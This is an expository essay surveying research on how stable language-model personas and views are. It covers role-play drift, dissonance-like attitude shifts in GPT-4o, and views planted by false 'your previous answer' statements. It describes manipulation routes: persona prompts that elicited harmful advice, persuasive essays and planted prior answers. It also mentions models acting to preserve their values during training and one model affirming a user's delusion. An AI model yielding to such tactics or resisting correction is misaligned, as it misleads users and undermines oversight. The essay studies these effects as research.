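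The stability Anthropic wants for Claude has a deliberate exception. Claude should not undermine the ability of Anthropic's legitimate decision-makers to correct, retrain or shut it down, because training may have given it flawed values without anyone noticing. It can object openly and refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape. The exception covers only legitimate control, so if someone steals the weights, Claude no longer has a reason to support that person's attempts to correct it.

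A model that followed all this perfectly would resist manipulative users and accept correction from its developer, but its attitude would do little to stop someone who stole its weights from fine-tuning it.

### Assigned characters fade

Models tend to return to their default character, which is the clearest sign that the default is strong. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, told seven models to play each of eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of more than 100 rounds. In some conversations, the user interviewed the character about its life and tastes, and in others the user made ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each conversation off at various points and asked test questions there.

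As the conversations went on, the models' style and knowledge matched their assigned characters less closely, and their answers to personality questions moved towards those the same model gave with no character assigned. By the last round, the number of word patterns that distinguished answers given with a character from those given without one had fallen by 41%. The change was smaller in larger models, but it still occurred. All the conversations were much shorter than the context window, so the description of the character was still in the models' input.

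Fading also made the models safer. At the start, models playing a character were more willing than usual to answer harmful requests. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, at first gave advice on how to kill someone painfully, but it refused the same request after 102 rounds.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that a growing conversation dilutes the description of the character, making the character harder to sustain against the model's strong priors. The log-odds formula for in-context learning doesn't predict this by itself, since every reply in Lestat's voice should be further evidence that Lestat is speaking. But a request for a shortbread recipe is evidence that an assistant is speaking, because people usually ask assistants for such things. This would explain why characters faded faster in conversations about ordinary tasks. They faded in the interviews too, so the models probably also gave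 less weight to the description as it got further back in the conversation.

### The default drifts too

Some conversations move a model steadily away from its default character, so not every influence wears off. *The Assistant Axis* found this drift in conversations about philosophy and in ones resembling therapy, and it also shows what the drift depends on.

The researchers had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded their activations. They subtracted the models' average activations in these roles from their average as the default assistant, much as for a persona vector, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along it measures how much the model is behaving like its usual self. The researchers tracked this position through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The content of the user's latest message explained 53%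 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The position therefore depended mainly on what the user had just said, and less on where the model had been before.

Requests for checklists, edits or technical explanations kept the models near their default. Models moved away from it when users revealed emotional distress or pressed them to say what their existence was like. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B gradually came to support a user's belief that the model was conscious and that the user was a pioneer. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, it reassured the user that they were not losing touch with reality.

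The models could also move back toward their usual character. In another conversation, the researchers made Qwen play a broker who sold inside information, and it answered several unethical requests. After a few ordinary questions about investing, its position returned to the normal range. It then refused to help with a fake passport in half of the runs.

These results fit with how assigned characters fade. Everyday tasks draw a model towards its default whether it started as Lestat or as a corrupt broker, while intimate or philosophical conversations can draw it away. In both cases, the user's messages cause much of the shift. We would expect a person committed to an identity to influence the direction too, by correcting the other person or changing the subject.

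The three models had 27 to 70 billion parameters and did not use extended reasoning. Other models simulated the users. Newer and larger models may drift less with real people.

The researchers could also stop much of the drift from outside. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum position on the axis:

new h = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer of the model, v is the axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the current position and τ is the minimum. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2v, which moves the position to 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes. Applying the formula to several layers at once cut harmful replies to role-play attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. This method makes a model more stable, but only whoever runs the model can apply it, and they can switch it off.

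### How deeply does a model hold a persona?

A model can adopt a new name without adopting the values that go with it. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) measured the two separately, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Adoption depth measures whether a model speaks as the persona and keeps doing so when asked to step out of the role. Value drift measures how far its answers move towards harm, for example when someone asks for dangerous information.

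They turned GPT-4.1 into Lord Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in four ways.

| Method | Adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 examples in the context window | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Fine-tuning, with the persona tied to a trigger tag | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version with 32 examples refused and the other three gave advice. The name a model gives itself is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave.

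The system prompt beat fine-tuning, which is surprising because prompted characters broke so easily in Maiya and colleagues' experiment. That experiment used much smaller models and trained them on far more than a persona's name and biography. The wording of the prompt also mattered. Berczi and colleagues had told GPT-4.1 to answer every question in character. When the prompt was only "You are Lord Voldemort", adoption depth was still 0.85 but value drift fell to 0.18. Much of the harmful behaviour seems to have come from following the instruction to stay in character.

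Claude Haiku 4.5 was much harder to change. With a system prompt, its adoption depth for Voldemort was 0.35, compared with 0.96 for Llama 3.3 70B. It rarely refused to say who it was, but it kept answering as an assistant much more often than GPT-4.1 did. Berczi and colleagues think Anthropic's character and safety training is the likely reason. That is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways, and no one compared versions of Claude with and without character training. The project is still in progress, and most scores rest on only eight samples per question.

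### Commitment or high prior odds?

High prior odds for the default persona are enough to explain most of this evidence. A model leaves its most likely persona when the text strongly favors another, and returns to it otherwise. The scores don't show whether Claude Haiku 4.5 resists change because its default persona is especially probable or because it treats attempts to change its persona differently from other text.

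A person committed to an identity gives less weight to evidence that threatens it, or acts to restore it, even when they are no more confident in it than in their other beliefs. Some models have acted to preserve their values during training, which is closer to commitment than anything described above. But they may have done so only because the character they were playing would.

Researchers could separate an identity commitment from a habit by training two copies of a model to show the same habit, such as admitting uncertainty, equally often. One copy would also train on first-person statements that the habit is part of who it is. The other would instead train on extra examples of the habit, with the total amount of text kept equal. The researchers would check that both copies started with the same odds of dropping the habit, then fill their context windows with the same examples of overconfident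 answers.

If only prior odds matter, both copies should drop the habit after about the same number of contrary examples. If the first copy consistently needs more examples, it is giving them less weight, and the self-description is protecting the habit in a way that its starting probability can't explain. The researchers could then fine-tune both copies on the same overconfident answers. The first copy might lose the habit just as quickly as the second, in which case the commitment would protect the habit from users but not from anyone who can train the model.

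## Do models show cognitive dissonance, and would it protect them?

People who write an essay arguing for something they oppose tend to become slightly less opposed to it. OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted much further in a similar experiment, especially when the prompt said it could choose which essay to write. Psychologists disagree about whether this resembles cognitive dissonance or is an ordinary effect of text in the context window. Either way, the model becomes easier to change, because its stated view shifts towards whatever someone gets it to write.

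### Festinger's theory

In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort when two related thoughts conflict, and that they try to get rid of this discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance.

Suppose a man who thinks of himself as honest has just lied to a colleague. He could change his attitude by deciding that lying is sometimes fine, or change his behaviour by confessing. He could also justify the lie, for example by telling himself that it spared the colleague's feelings, or dismiss it as too small to matter.

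According to *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction*, a review, Festinger measured dissonance by the proportion of conflicting to agreeing thoughts, with important thoughts counting for more. Psychologists often write this as:

dissonance = D / (D + C)

In this example, D is the total weight, or importance, of the thoughts that conflict with having lied, and C is the total weight of those that fit with it. To use invented numbers, if the man's belief in honesty has a weight of 6 and his reasons for lying have a weight of 2, dissonance is 0.75. Another excuse with a weight of 4 would lower it to 0.5. He could also lower it to 0.5 by deciding that honesty matters little in this case, which would cut the weight of that belief from 6 to 2.

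People resolve dissonance by changing whichever thought is easiest to change. If honesty is central to how the man sees himself, he may confess or refuse to lie next time, and dissonance then protects his character. But he can't undo the lie, and if he would lose his job by confessing, he may find it easier to care less about honesty.

The classic experiments studied cases like this, in which people had already acted and could only change their minds. *Cognitive Dissonance*, a teaching text by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, describes the best known one, published by Festinger and James Carlsmith in 1959. Participants did a boring task and were then paid either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that it was interesting. Those who got $1 later rated the task as more interesting than those who got $20 did. The usual explanation is that $20 is a good enough reason to lie, so the better-paid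 participants could go on thinking that the task was boring.

Later researchers varied choice instead of payment. They asked people to write an essay against their own view, reminding some that they could refuse and telling others to do it. An order also gives people a reason for writing the essay, so the theory predicts that those who feel free to refuse will change their views more, and early studies found this.

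If that is right, someone who wants to change another person's mind should avoid force and ask for something small enough that the person agrees willingly. The American prisoners in Korea criticised themselves under duress, so the theory predicts few sincere conversions, which is what Schein found. However, the camps differed from a laboratory in too many ways for this to be much of a test.

### Bem's rival account

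The psychologist Daniel Bem argued that the same results can be explained without discomfort. In his self-perception theory, people work out their own attitudes partly from what they have done, much as they would work out someone else's. A participant who praised a task for $1 concludes that he must have liked it, while one who got $20 concludes that he did it for the money.

In 1967 Bem described the boring-task experiment to outsiders and asked them to guess how a participant had rated the task. Like the real ratings, their guesses were higher for the participant paid $1. The outsiders had no conflict of their own to resolve, so inference alone can produce this pattern.

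Psychologists eventually treated the two theories as suited to different cases. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect* explains that self-perception seems to fit people whose attitudes are vague, while dissonance fits people whose actions clearly contradict their beliefs. Neither process reliably protects existing attitudes, because both can change them to match what the person has just done.

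### The large replication

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the essay experiment with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based their study on a 1983 experiment that had only ten people in each group and reported a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations.

Most laboratories told students that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees, and gave them up to five minutes to write arguments in favour. Some students were first reminded that they could refuse, while others were just told to write. A third group could also refuse, but suggested other policies instead of arguing for the rise. Nearly all the laboratories had asked students for their opinions at least a week earlier, so they could measure how much each student's opinion changed.

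| Group | Change in attitude (9-point scale) | Felt free to decline (1 to 9) | Felt conflicted while writing (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, free to refuse | 1.00 | 6.50 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the policy, told to write | 0.97 | 4.44 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other policies, free to refuse | 0.47 | 6.91 | 1.89 |

Freedom of choice made no measurable difference to students' attitudes, although those who could refuse did feel freer. But writing in favour of the policy moved attitudes about half a point more than writing about something else, an effect of 0.31 standard deviations. That is a small change, and the students who had chosen to argue for the policy still rated it only 2.6 out of 9 on average.

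Willem Sleegers, one of the lead researchers, told the Association for Psychological Science that the essay's effect tends to support dissonance theory's core hypothesis (*Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*). Students who argued for the policy felt more uncomfortable and conflicted, which dissonance theory predicts and self-perception theory does not.

But the more conflicted a student in the first group felt, the less favourable they were to the policy afterwards. If discomfort had driven the change, the most conflicted students should have changed their views most. Perhaps the students with the strongest objections felt the most conflict and also changed their views least. Students may also have changed their views simply because they found some of their own arguments convincing, a possibility Vaidis and colleagues could not rule out.

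### The critics and the authors' answer

Other psychologists soon offered reasons why choice might still matter. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that even the students who were told to write the essay reported feeling moderately free, averaging near the middle of the scale, so they too may have felt enough dissonance to change their attitudes. In *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (2024), Pauer, Linne and Erb reanalysed the data according to how free each student reported feeling. Among students who argued for the policy, only those who reported a high degree of freedom shifted their attitudes toward the essay's position.

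Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*. They found nine earlier studies in which people without a choice had felt even freer, yet the researchers had still taken the results as support for the theory. They also warned that the reanalysis only shows a correlation. Someone who strongly objects to higher fees might both feel less free while writing and be less likely to change their mind. And in the group that wrote about other policies, people who felt freer changed their minds less, which dissonance theory doesn't explain.

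Critics also suggested that the pandemic, the length of the essays or a short task before them might have removed the effect. Sleegers and colleagues replied that if a brief earlier task can do that, the effect would hardly ever occur in daily life, where people are almost always doing something beforehand.

Their survey of 104 earlier essay experiments is harder to rebut. The average group had about 17 people, while detecting an effect of the usual size in social psychology takes about 86 per group. None of the experiments had groups that large, and none registered its analysis in advance. Experiments this small miss many real effects, so the many positive results in print suggest that researchers left many failures unpublished. The effect of choice could still be real under some conditions, but the older studies are no longer a good reason to expect it.

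Evidence from outside the laboratory supports the same conclusion. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary, draws on research into military conscription, student hazing and failed prophecies. People who took part in something effortful or unpleasant generally didn't come to view it more favourably, and cults did not tend to survive when their prophecies failed. However, conscription is a poor test of whether choice matters, because conscripts don't choose to serve.

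### GPT-4o writes about Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, gave GPT-4o a version of the essay experiment. It wrote 150 essays, each in a separate conversation. Fifty praised Vladimir Putin, 50 criticised him, and 50 were about the normal distribution, the bell curve used in statistics. The prompt for the Putin essays told GPT-4o that it could choose whether to praise or criticise him, but that one of the two would be more useful to the researchers.

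The researchers then told GPT-4o that it would next do an unrelated task. They asked it to ignore the essay and give its "true perceptions" of Putin, based on its broad knowledge. It answered four questions about his leadership and his effect on Russia, each on a seven-point scale. They asked each question in a separate branch of the conversation, so one answer couldn't influence another.

The essay still made a large difference. GPT-4o rated Putin 2.2 standard deviations higher after praising him, and 1.8 lower after criticising him, than after conversations about the normal distribution.

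In a second experiment with 900 conversations, half the prompts offered the choice. The table gives the average rating for each group of 150 conversations, in standard deviations from the overall average.

| Essay | No choice | Apparent choice |
|---|---|---|
| Praising Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Unrelated | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Criticising Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
| Gap between praise and criticism | 1.76 | 2.32 |

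Apparent choice widened the gap by about a third. Its effect seems smaller for the critical essays partly because the choice wording made ratings slightly more favourable regardless of the essay.

GPT-4o might have written better essays when it had a choice, and then been influenced more by them. To check this, Lehr and colleagues had Claude 3.5 rate the 600 Putin essays for quality and for how positive they were. Controlling for those ratings hardly changed the effect of choice.

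Lehr and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o has functional analogues of the human drive for consistency and sense of self. They don't claim that it is conscious or feels discomfort, and they say the effect is probably a kind of mimicry. They also accept that text in the context window may explain part of it. Three-quarters of the gap between praise and criticism appeared even when GPT-4o had no choice about which to write, whereas most of the classic studies found little change in people who had no choice.

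The effects look larger than human ones partly because the researchers measured them in standard deviations, dividing the shift by the spread of scores. In the human replication, attitudes varied a lot, so a shift of half a point was only 0.31 standard deviations. If the spread had been 0.3 points, the same shift would have been about 1.8. Repeated conversations with one model probably vary much less than people do, so comparing raw shifts on the same scale would be fairer.

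Dissonance also has slight difficulty explaining why the shifts went in both directions. Someone who dislikes Putin feels no conflict when criticising him, so only praise should create much dissonance. GPT-4o may have started neutral enough for either essay to conflict with its view. But it would also shift in both directions, whatever its starting view, if it simply treated the essay as evidence of the writer's opinion.

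### A sense of self, or an effect of the prompt?

Lehr and colleagues base their argument for a sense of self mainly on the effect of choice. They argue that if the ratings merely followed the tone of earlier text, it shouldn't matter whether the prompt gave an order or offered a choice.

In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) object that the context window is "a fact, not a rival hypothesis". Everything a model does in a conversation depends on the text in its window, including how it responds to an offer of choice. Seemingly irrelevant details of a prompt can change a model's answers in odd ways, and explaining this doesn't require assuming that the model has a sense of self. In the preprint of their letter, they also report that an essay's tone shifted GPT-4o's ratings of Putin regardless of who had written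 the essay.

In *Reply to Cummins et al.* (2025), Lehr and colleagues deny that they treated GPT-4o as human, since they had written of mimicry and ruled out conclusions about sentience. They also present new data that they say invalidate the critics' evidence. In any case, the critics' finding that reading an essay can be enough to shift the ratings doesn't explain why offering a choice makes the shift larger.

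However, an effect of the context window could easily depend on choice if the model uses the text as evidence about its writer. Praise that someone chose to write is better evidence of their opinion than praise they wrote under orders. Bem's outsiders reasoned similarly about a stranger, so the pattern doesn't require the model to have a self, or even to treat the essay as its own. In the log-odds formula for in-context learning, an offer of choice would raise γ, the weight of each example.

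Researchers could test this explanation by giving the same conversations to a second model and asking it to guess how the writer would rate Putin. If its guesses also showed the extra gap when the writer had a choice, the effect would not be evidence that GPT-4o has a sense of self. If only GPT-4o's own ratings showed the extra gap, Lehr and colleagues' interpretation would be more convincing.

Other models don't necessarily behave like GPT-4o. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 play participants in three classic experiments, including the boring task. When the model had no special instructions, its attitudes did not change in any condition.

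The researchers then gave the model reasoning steps based on one theory at a time. In the version based on Festinger, the model had to look for conflicts among its thoughts and choose a way to resolve them. In the version based on the psychologist Elliot Aronson, only conflicts that threatened the participant's sense of being moral or competent counted. In the version based on Bem, the model had to infer attitudes from behaviour. All three versions produced the classic results after the researchers adjusted the simulations by hand. A model's answers in such experiments therefore can't show by themselves which process produced them.

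### Did GPT-4o learn the effect from the literature?

GPT-4o showed the effect of choice that Vaidis and colleagues failed to find in people, possibly because models learn from decades of papers and textbooks that describe the effect as established. A model could then reproduce what psychologists have written about people, even where it isn't true.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, developed a way to test for this but did not apply it to dissonance. He ran five other classic experiments on models, sometimes naming the experiment in the prompt and sometimes presenting it as a routine task. He also compared the textbook version of each experiment with a version that had the same structure but used invented material.

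The table shows four of the experiments' results for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Conformity is the share of cases in which the model went along with a group's obviously wrong answer. Framing is how much more often it chose a safe option when the prompt described outcomes as gains instead of losses. Anchoring runs from 0, where an irrelevant number had no effect on the model's estimate, to about 1, where the estimate followed it completely. Sunk cost is how much more often the model continued a failing project when told that money had already been spent.

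| Effect | Textbook, not named | Textbook, named | Invented, not named | Invented, named | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Framing | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Anchoring | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Sunk cost | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The conformity and framing effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. In the conformity test, the model sometimes gave the correct answer and then wrote it would follow the group anyway. Llama 3.3 70B showed a clearer sign of memorisation. When told that it was agreeable and that the test was about conformity, it conformed 46% of the time on the textbook version and 4% on the invented one.

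Memory of particular texts can't fully explain the framing effect, which was larger with invented material, although Bose used only one scenario of each kind. The model may have learned how such experiments are generally supposed to turn out, or it may have treated the experiment's name as an instruction.

Anchoring did not depend on the name. It appeared only for invented quantities, where the number in the prompt was the model's only clue, so using that number may have been sensible.

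The sunk-cost result is the closest to dissonance, because people may keep spending on a project partly to justify what they have already spent. GPT-OSS-120B never did this to any meaningful extent. But the prompts stated that the project had poor prospects and that stopping would be cheaper, which made the right choice easy.

These findings make it less likely that GPT-4o was just reproducing a famous result. Lehr and colleagues presented their experiment as a request for essays, and Putin is not the usual topic in such experiments. In Bose's study, the effects that seemed to depend on recognising the experiment vanished when it wasn't named. But Lehr and colleagues borrowed their offer of choice from standard human experiments, and Bose did not test whether a model can recognise an experiment from familiar wording alone. Four of his five experiments also used only GPT-OSS-120B.

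A better test would repeat the Putin experiment but offer the choice in words that don't resemble the published versions. If the effect disappeared, GPT-4o probably learned it from the literature. If it remained, inference about the writer would be the more likely explanation, because that should work with any wording that makes the choice clear.

### Would it protect a model?

Dissonance could protect a model when it decides whether to write something. A person committed to honesty may refuse to lie, and so have no lie to justify later. The Putin experiment couldn't measure this protection because the researchers discarded and reran the few conversations in which GPT-4o refused. The human studies have a similar gap, because many earlier researchers excluded people who refused to write the essay or argued their own side. These are often the people with the firmest attitudes.

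Once a model has written an essay, its tendency to stay consistent with that essay makes its stated views easier to change. GPT-4o rated Putin more favorably after writing a positive essay about him and less favorably after writing a negative one, even when explicitly told to set the essay aside. Someone who wants a different answer can therefore ask for a persuasive essay first. Models usually agree to write such essays, because students and speechwriters have good reasons to want them.

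Apparent choice may make this tactic stronger. In the worked example for in-context learning, a model that favours its default persona by 6 in log odds switches after 36 examples. If offering a choice raised the weight of each example by a third, the model would switch after about 20. This only illustrates how large such an effect could be, since ratings of Putin are not log odds of a persona.

A developer could use the same effect to protect a model by having it write in support of its values at the start of each conversation. That text would count as evidence for the default character, but users could still add as much opposing text as the context window allows.

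A model's existing knowledge seems to protect it better. Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, challenged four models on 12 health claims, varying the authority of the source and the quality of the evidence. The models differed considerably in how easily they changed their answers, but none changed its answers much on clearly false claims. High confidence in the original answer would be enough to explain this resistance, without any drive for consistency.

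The effect of an essay also lasts only while the essay stays in the context window. When a new conversation starts without it, the change ends, and so would any protection the model had gained by writing in favour of its values. People also need to remember what they did. After choosing between two items they like about equally, they tend to rate the chosen one higher, but Hagège, Chammat and colleagues (2018), in *Suggestion of self-(in)coherence modulates cognitive dissonance*, report that this happens only for choices that people remember correctly, whether or not they have amnesia.

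Fine-tuning can make such a change last, but giving an outside reason for the behaviour may prevent the change, much as the $20 payment did. In GPT-4o, saying that the insecure code was for a security class seems to have prevented it, though Nadaf found no such effect in a smaller model. A developer who has to train a model on unwanted behaviour could include a harmless reason for it, but someone who wants to corrupt the model can leave the reason out.

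## Do models defend a position because it is their own?

People often defend a view more firmly once they have stated it, and language models do something similar. In one experiment, Google's Gemma 3 12B changed 13% of its answers when it could see what it had said before, and 33% when it couldn't. But a model's record of what it said earlier is mainly the text in its context window, so anyone who can write that text can give it a position to defend. Newer models accept a planted position much less often, although several of them readily adopt a view when the prompt tells them to consider it.

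### How people resist a challenge

People who can't avoid a challenge to their views can still resist it, for example by judging opposing evidence more harshly. In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and the other that it doesn't. Each group thought the study supporting its own view was better. Some of this harshness is reasonable, because someone with good grounds for a belief should suspect a mistake in a study that contradicts it. It becomes a bias when the suspicion goes further than those grounds justify.

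People also dismiss views that are too far from their own. Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland used the term "latitude of acceptance" for the range of positions a person is willing to consider. Someone who wants a top tax rate of 40% might be persuaded to accept 45%, but an argument for 90% may not change their view.

People tend to stand by a view once they have stated it, partly because contradicting themselves is uncomfortable, as dissonance theory holds. Having an ally also helps them stand by it. In the 1950s, Solomon Asch asked people to match the lengths of lines after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. The participants went along with the group about a third of the time, but only about a quarter as often when one of the actors gave the right answer. Vernon Allen and John Levine reported in 1968 that a single ally also helps people resist a majority on matters of opinion.

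### Seeing the earlier answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then gave the model advice from a fictional second model, which agreed, disagreed or gave no answer, and told it how often this adviser was right, from 50% to 100% of the time. In half the trials the model could see its own first answer, and in the other half the researchers replaced that answer with "xx". This experiment would not work on people, because they would remember their first answer.

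Gemma 3 12B answered 2,000 questions under every combination of these conditions. It changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when the answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. With no advice, it never changed a visible answer. The trials with a hidden answer and no advice measure how often a model changes its answer for no particular reason. Geng and colleagues' debate and reading experiments lacked this control.

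The table shows how often four models changed their answers when the adviser disagreed.

| Model | Answer visible | Answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 39% | 85% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 88% |
| o1-preview | 36% | 82% |

Seeing its own answer did little to stop GPT-4o from changing it when an adviser disagreed. Without advice, the model changed 0.7% of its answers when they were visible and 35% when they were hidden, but this gap almost disappeared when the adviser disagreed.

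### How much should advice count?

To judge whether the models gave the advice the right weight, Kumaran and colleagues compared them with an ideal Bayesian observer, an imaginary reasoner that updates its confidence exactly as probability theory requires. If p is the observer's confidence in its first answer and r is how often the adviser is right, its confidence after the adviser disagrees should be:

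new confidence = p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r)

Suppose the observer is 80% sure of answer b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks answer a. If b is correct, the adviser is wrong, which happens 30% of the time, so this case has a probability of 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. If a is correct, the adviser is right, and the probability is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. The observer's new confidence in b is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%, so it should be less sure but keep its answer.

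When Gemma 3 12B couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, on average. In this example, an overreaction of that size would lower its confidence from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch its answer to a. Agreeing advice moved Gemma's confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should have.

The formula also implies that the observer should switch only if its confidence in its answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy. An adviser who is right half the time is no better than a coin toss, so its advice should never change a confident answer. But Gemma was more likely than not to switch unless it started at least 77% sure. That threshold rose to 92% for advisers who were right 60% of the time and 96% for those who were right 70% of the time.

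Gemma gave opposing evidence too much weight, which is the opposite of the human bias. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may have made models too deferential, but deference alone should have made them give too much weight to agreement as well.

When Gemma could see its answer, it gave too much weight to both the answer and the objection. The two errors partly cancelled out, leaving it about 9 percentage points more confident than the ideal observer. In GPT-4o the objection mattered more, leaving it 25 points less confident than it should have been. Gemma's fairly sensible result therefore seems to be a coincidence and isn't good evidence that the model weighs criticism well.

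### Does it matter whose answer it is?

A model might stick to a visible answer just by copying it. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed 75% of the substituted answers, compared with 9% of its own, so it was still considering the question. This suggests that a model doesn't stick strongly to an earlier answer when it can easily see that the answer is wrong.

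The effect depended on whose answer it was supposed to be. When Gemma was told that the first answer came from another model, it changed that answer 33% of the time when the answer was visible and 31% when it was hidden. However, Gemma was also told that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which is a good reason to ignore its answer.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open models multiple-choice questions with one of the answers already filled in, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. The models then rated how likely that answer was to be right. On average, they were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident when the same answer appeared as their own rather than the user's, depending on the confidence measure. A tendency to agree with the user can't explain this, because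 it would make a model more confident in the user's answer.

Two of the three measures relied on the model's stated confidence, which may not reflect its actual confidence. Kumaran (2026) argues in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that such reports mostly reflect how ready a model is to commit to an answer. But the gap was still 16 points when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the model's internal probabilities instead.

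None of this requires a model to feel attached to its answers. An answer in the assistant's voice is stronger evidence of what the assistant thinks than the same text in a user's voice.

### Views that are too far away

In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) tested whether models have a latitude of acceptance. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas, such as whether it is acceptable to break a promise to prevent serious harm. The models answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer one option) to 7 (strongly prefer the other). The researchers recorded the probability of each of the seven answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they estimated these probabilities from 20 replies.

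They then reminded each model of its answer and gave it an argument for a position on the other side of the scale, between one and six steps away. When the position was two steps away, the probability that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would choose it rose by 39 percentage points. At three steps it rose by 11 points, and from four steps on it hardly rose.

Five of the eight models had a clear threshold beyond which arguments mostly failed to move them to the suggested position. The threshold ranged from 2.3 steps for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, to 4.5 for GPT-5.4. Wang and Koch conclude that newer models consider a wider range of views, but among the newest models only GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a clear threshold. DeepSeek-V3.2 didn't fit the pattern, since it was most receptive to positions four steps away.

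Models still moved toward positions beyond these thresholds. A model that answers 2 may move to 3 or 4 when given an argument for 7, which doesn't count as adopting the suggested position. Wang and Koch therefore also measured how much of the gap each model's average answer closed. Seven of the models closed 31% to 50% of the gap when the suggested position was at most two steps away, and 7% to 38% when it was four or more steps away.

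These shares make the resistance look stronger than it was, because a distant position leaves a bigger gap to close. GPT-5.4-mini closed 43% of the gap to nearby positions and 24% of the gap to distant ones. If those positions are two and five steps away, it moved about 0.9 steps for the nearby one and 1.2 for the distant one, which is slightly further. By the same rough calculation, only GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 clearly moved less for distant positions than for nearby ones. Sherif and Hovland's theory predicts that people will move less when a view is too far from theirs, so only these three models fit it well.

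Weaker arguments don't seem to explain the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated all the arguments without being told how far they were from a model's view, and adjusting for its ratings changed the effect of distance by at most 19%.

The distance effect largely disappeared on questions of fact. Wang and Koch gave four models arguments against 17 true answers, and only GPT-5.4-mini's response varied clearly with distance. Qwen 3.7 Max didn't move at all. Wang and Koch interpret this as a sign that the effect is specific to moral questions. But most of the models hardly moved on the facts at any distance, which left little for distance to affect, and 17 questions are too few to detect a weak effect.

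### Planting a view

In another experiment, Wang and Koch chose a position that the model did not favour and falsely told the model that it had given that answer before (for example, "Note that your previous answer was 2"). In other trials, they told the model to consider the position, said that some people found it reasonable, or described it as the previous answer of the user or another AI system.

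They counted a view as adopted if the model then rated it more likely than its original view. The table's last column shows how often a model kept an adopted view after reading an argument for its original one.

| Model | "Your previous answer" | Told to consider it | "Some people think" | User's answer | Another AI's answer | Kept after counterargument |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90% | 76% | 29% | 44% | 17% | 26% |
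| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 55% | 36% | 61% | 49% | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100% | 90% | 47% | 100% | 61% | 86% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 97% | 30% | 18% | 10% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12% | 85% | 7% | 11% | 8% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 53% | 9% | 14% | 10% | 29% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 42% | 73% | 28% | 13% | 14% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 54% | 6% | 12% | 7% | 47% |

When the prompt described views as the model's own, GPT-4o adopted about 90% of them and GPT-5.4 adopted 12%. Much of the effect depended on the word "your". In a smaller test on 20 dilemmas, GPT-4o adopted 81% of views when the prompt included the full sentence, but only 13% when the researchers left out "your".

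GPT-5.4's answers were much easier to change when the prompt told it to consider a position, and it adopted 85% of the views. It may have treated the prompt as an instruction to give that answer, in which case its view had not changed.

In Wang and Koch's test, seven of the eight models gave up most of their planted views when given a counterargument. This contradicts the paper's claims that the views are remarkably durable and that a counterargument removes only a minority of them. The test also repeated the planted line next to the counterargument, so a model that kept the view may just have been following that line.

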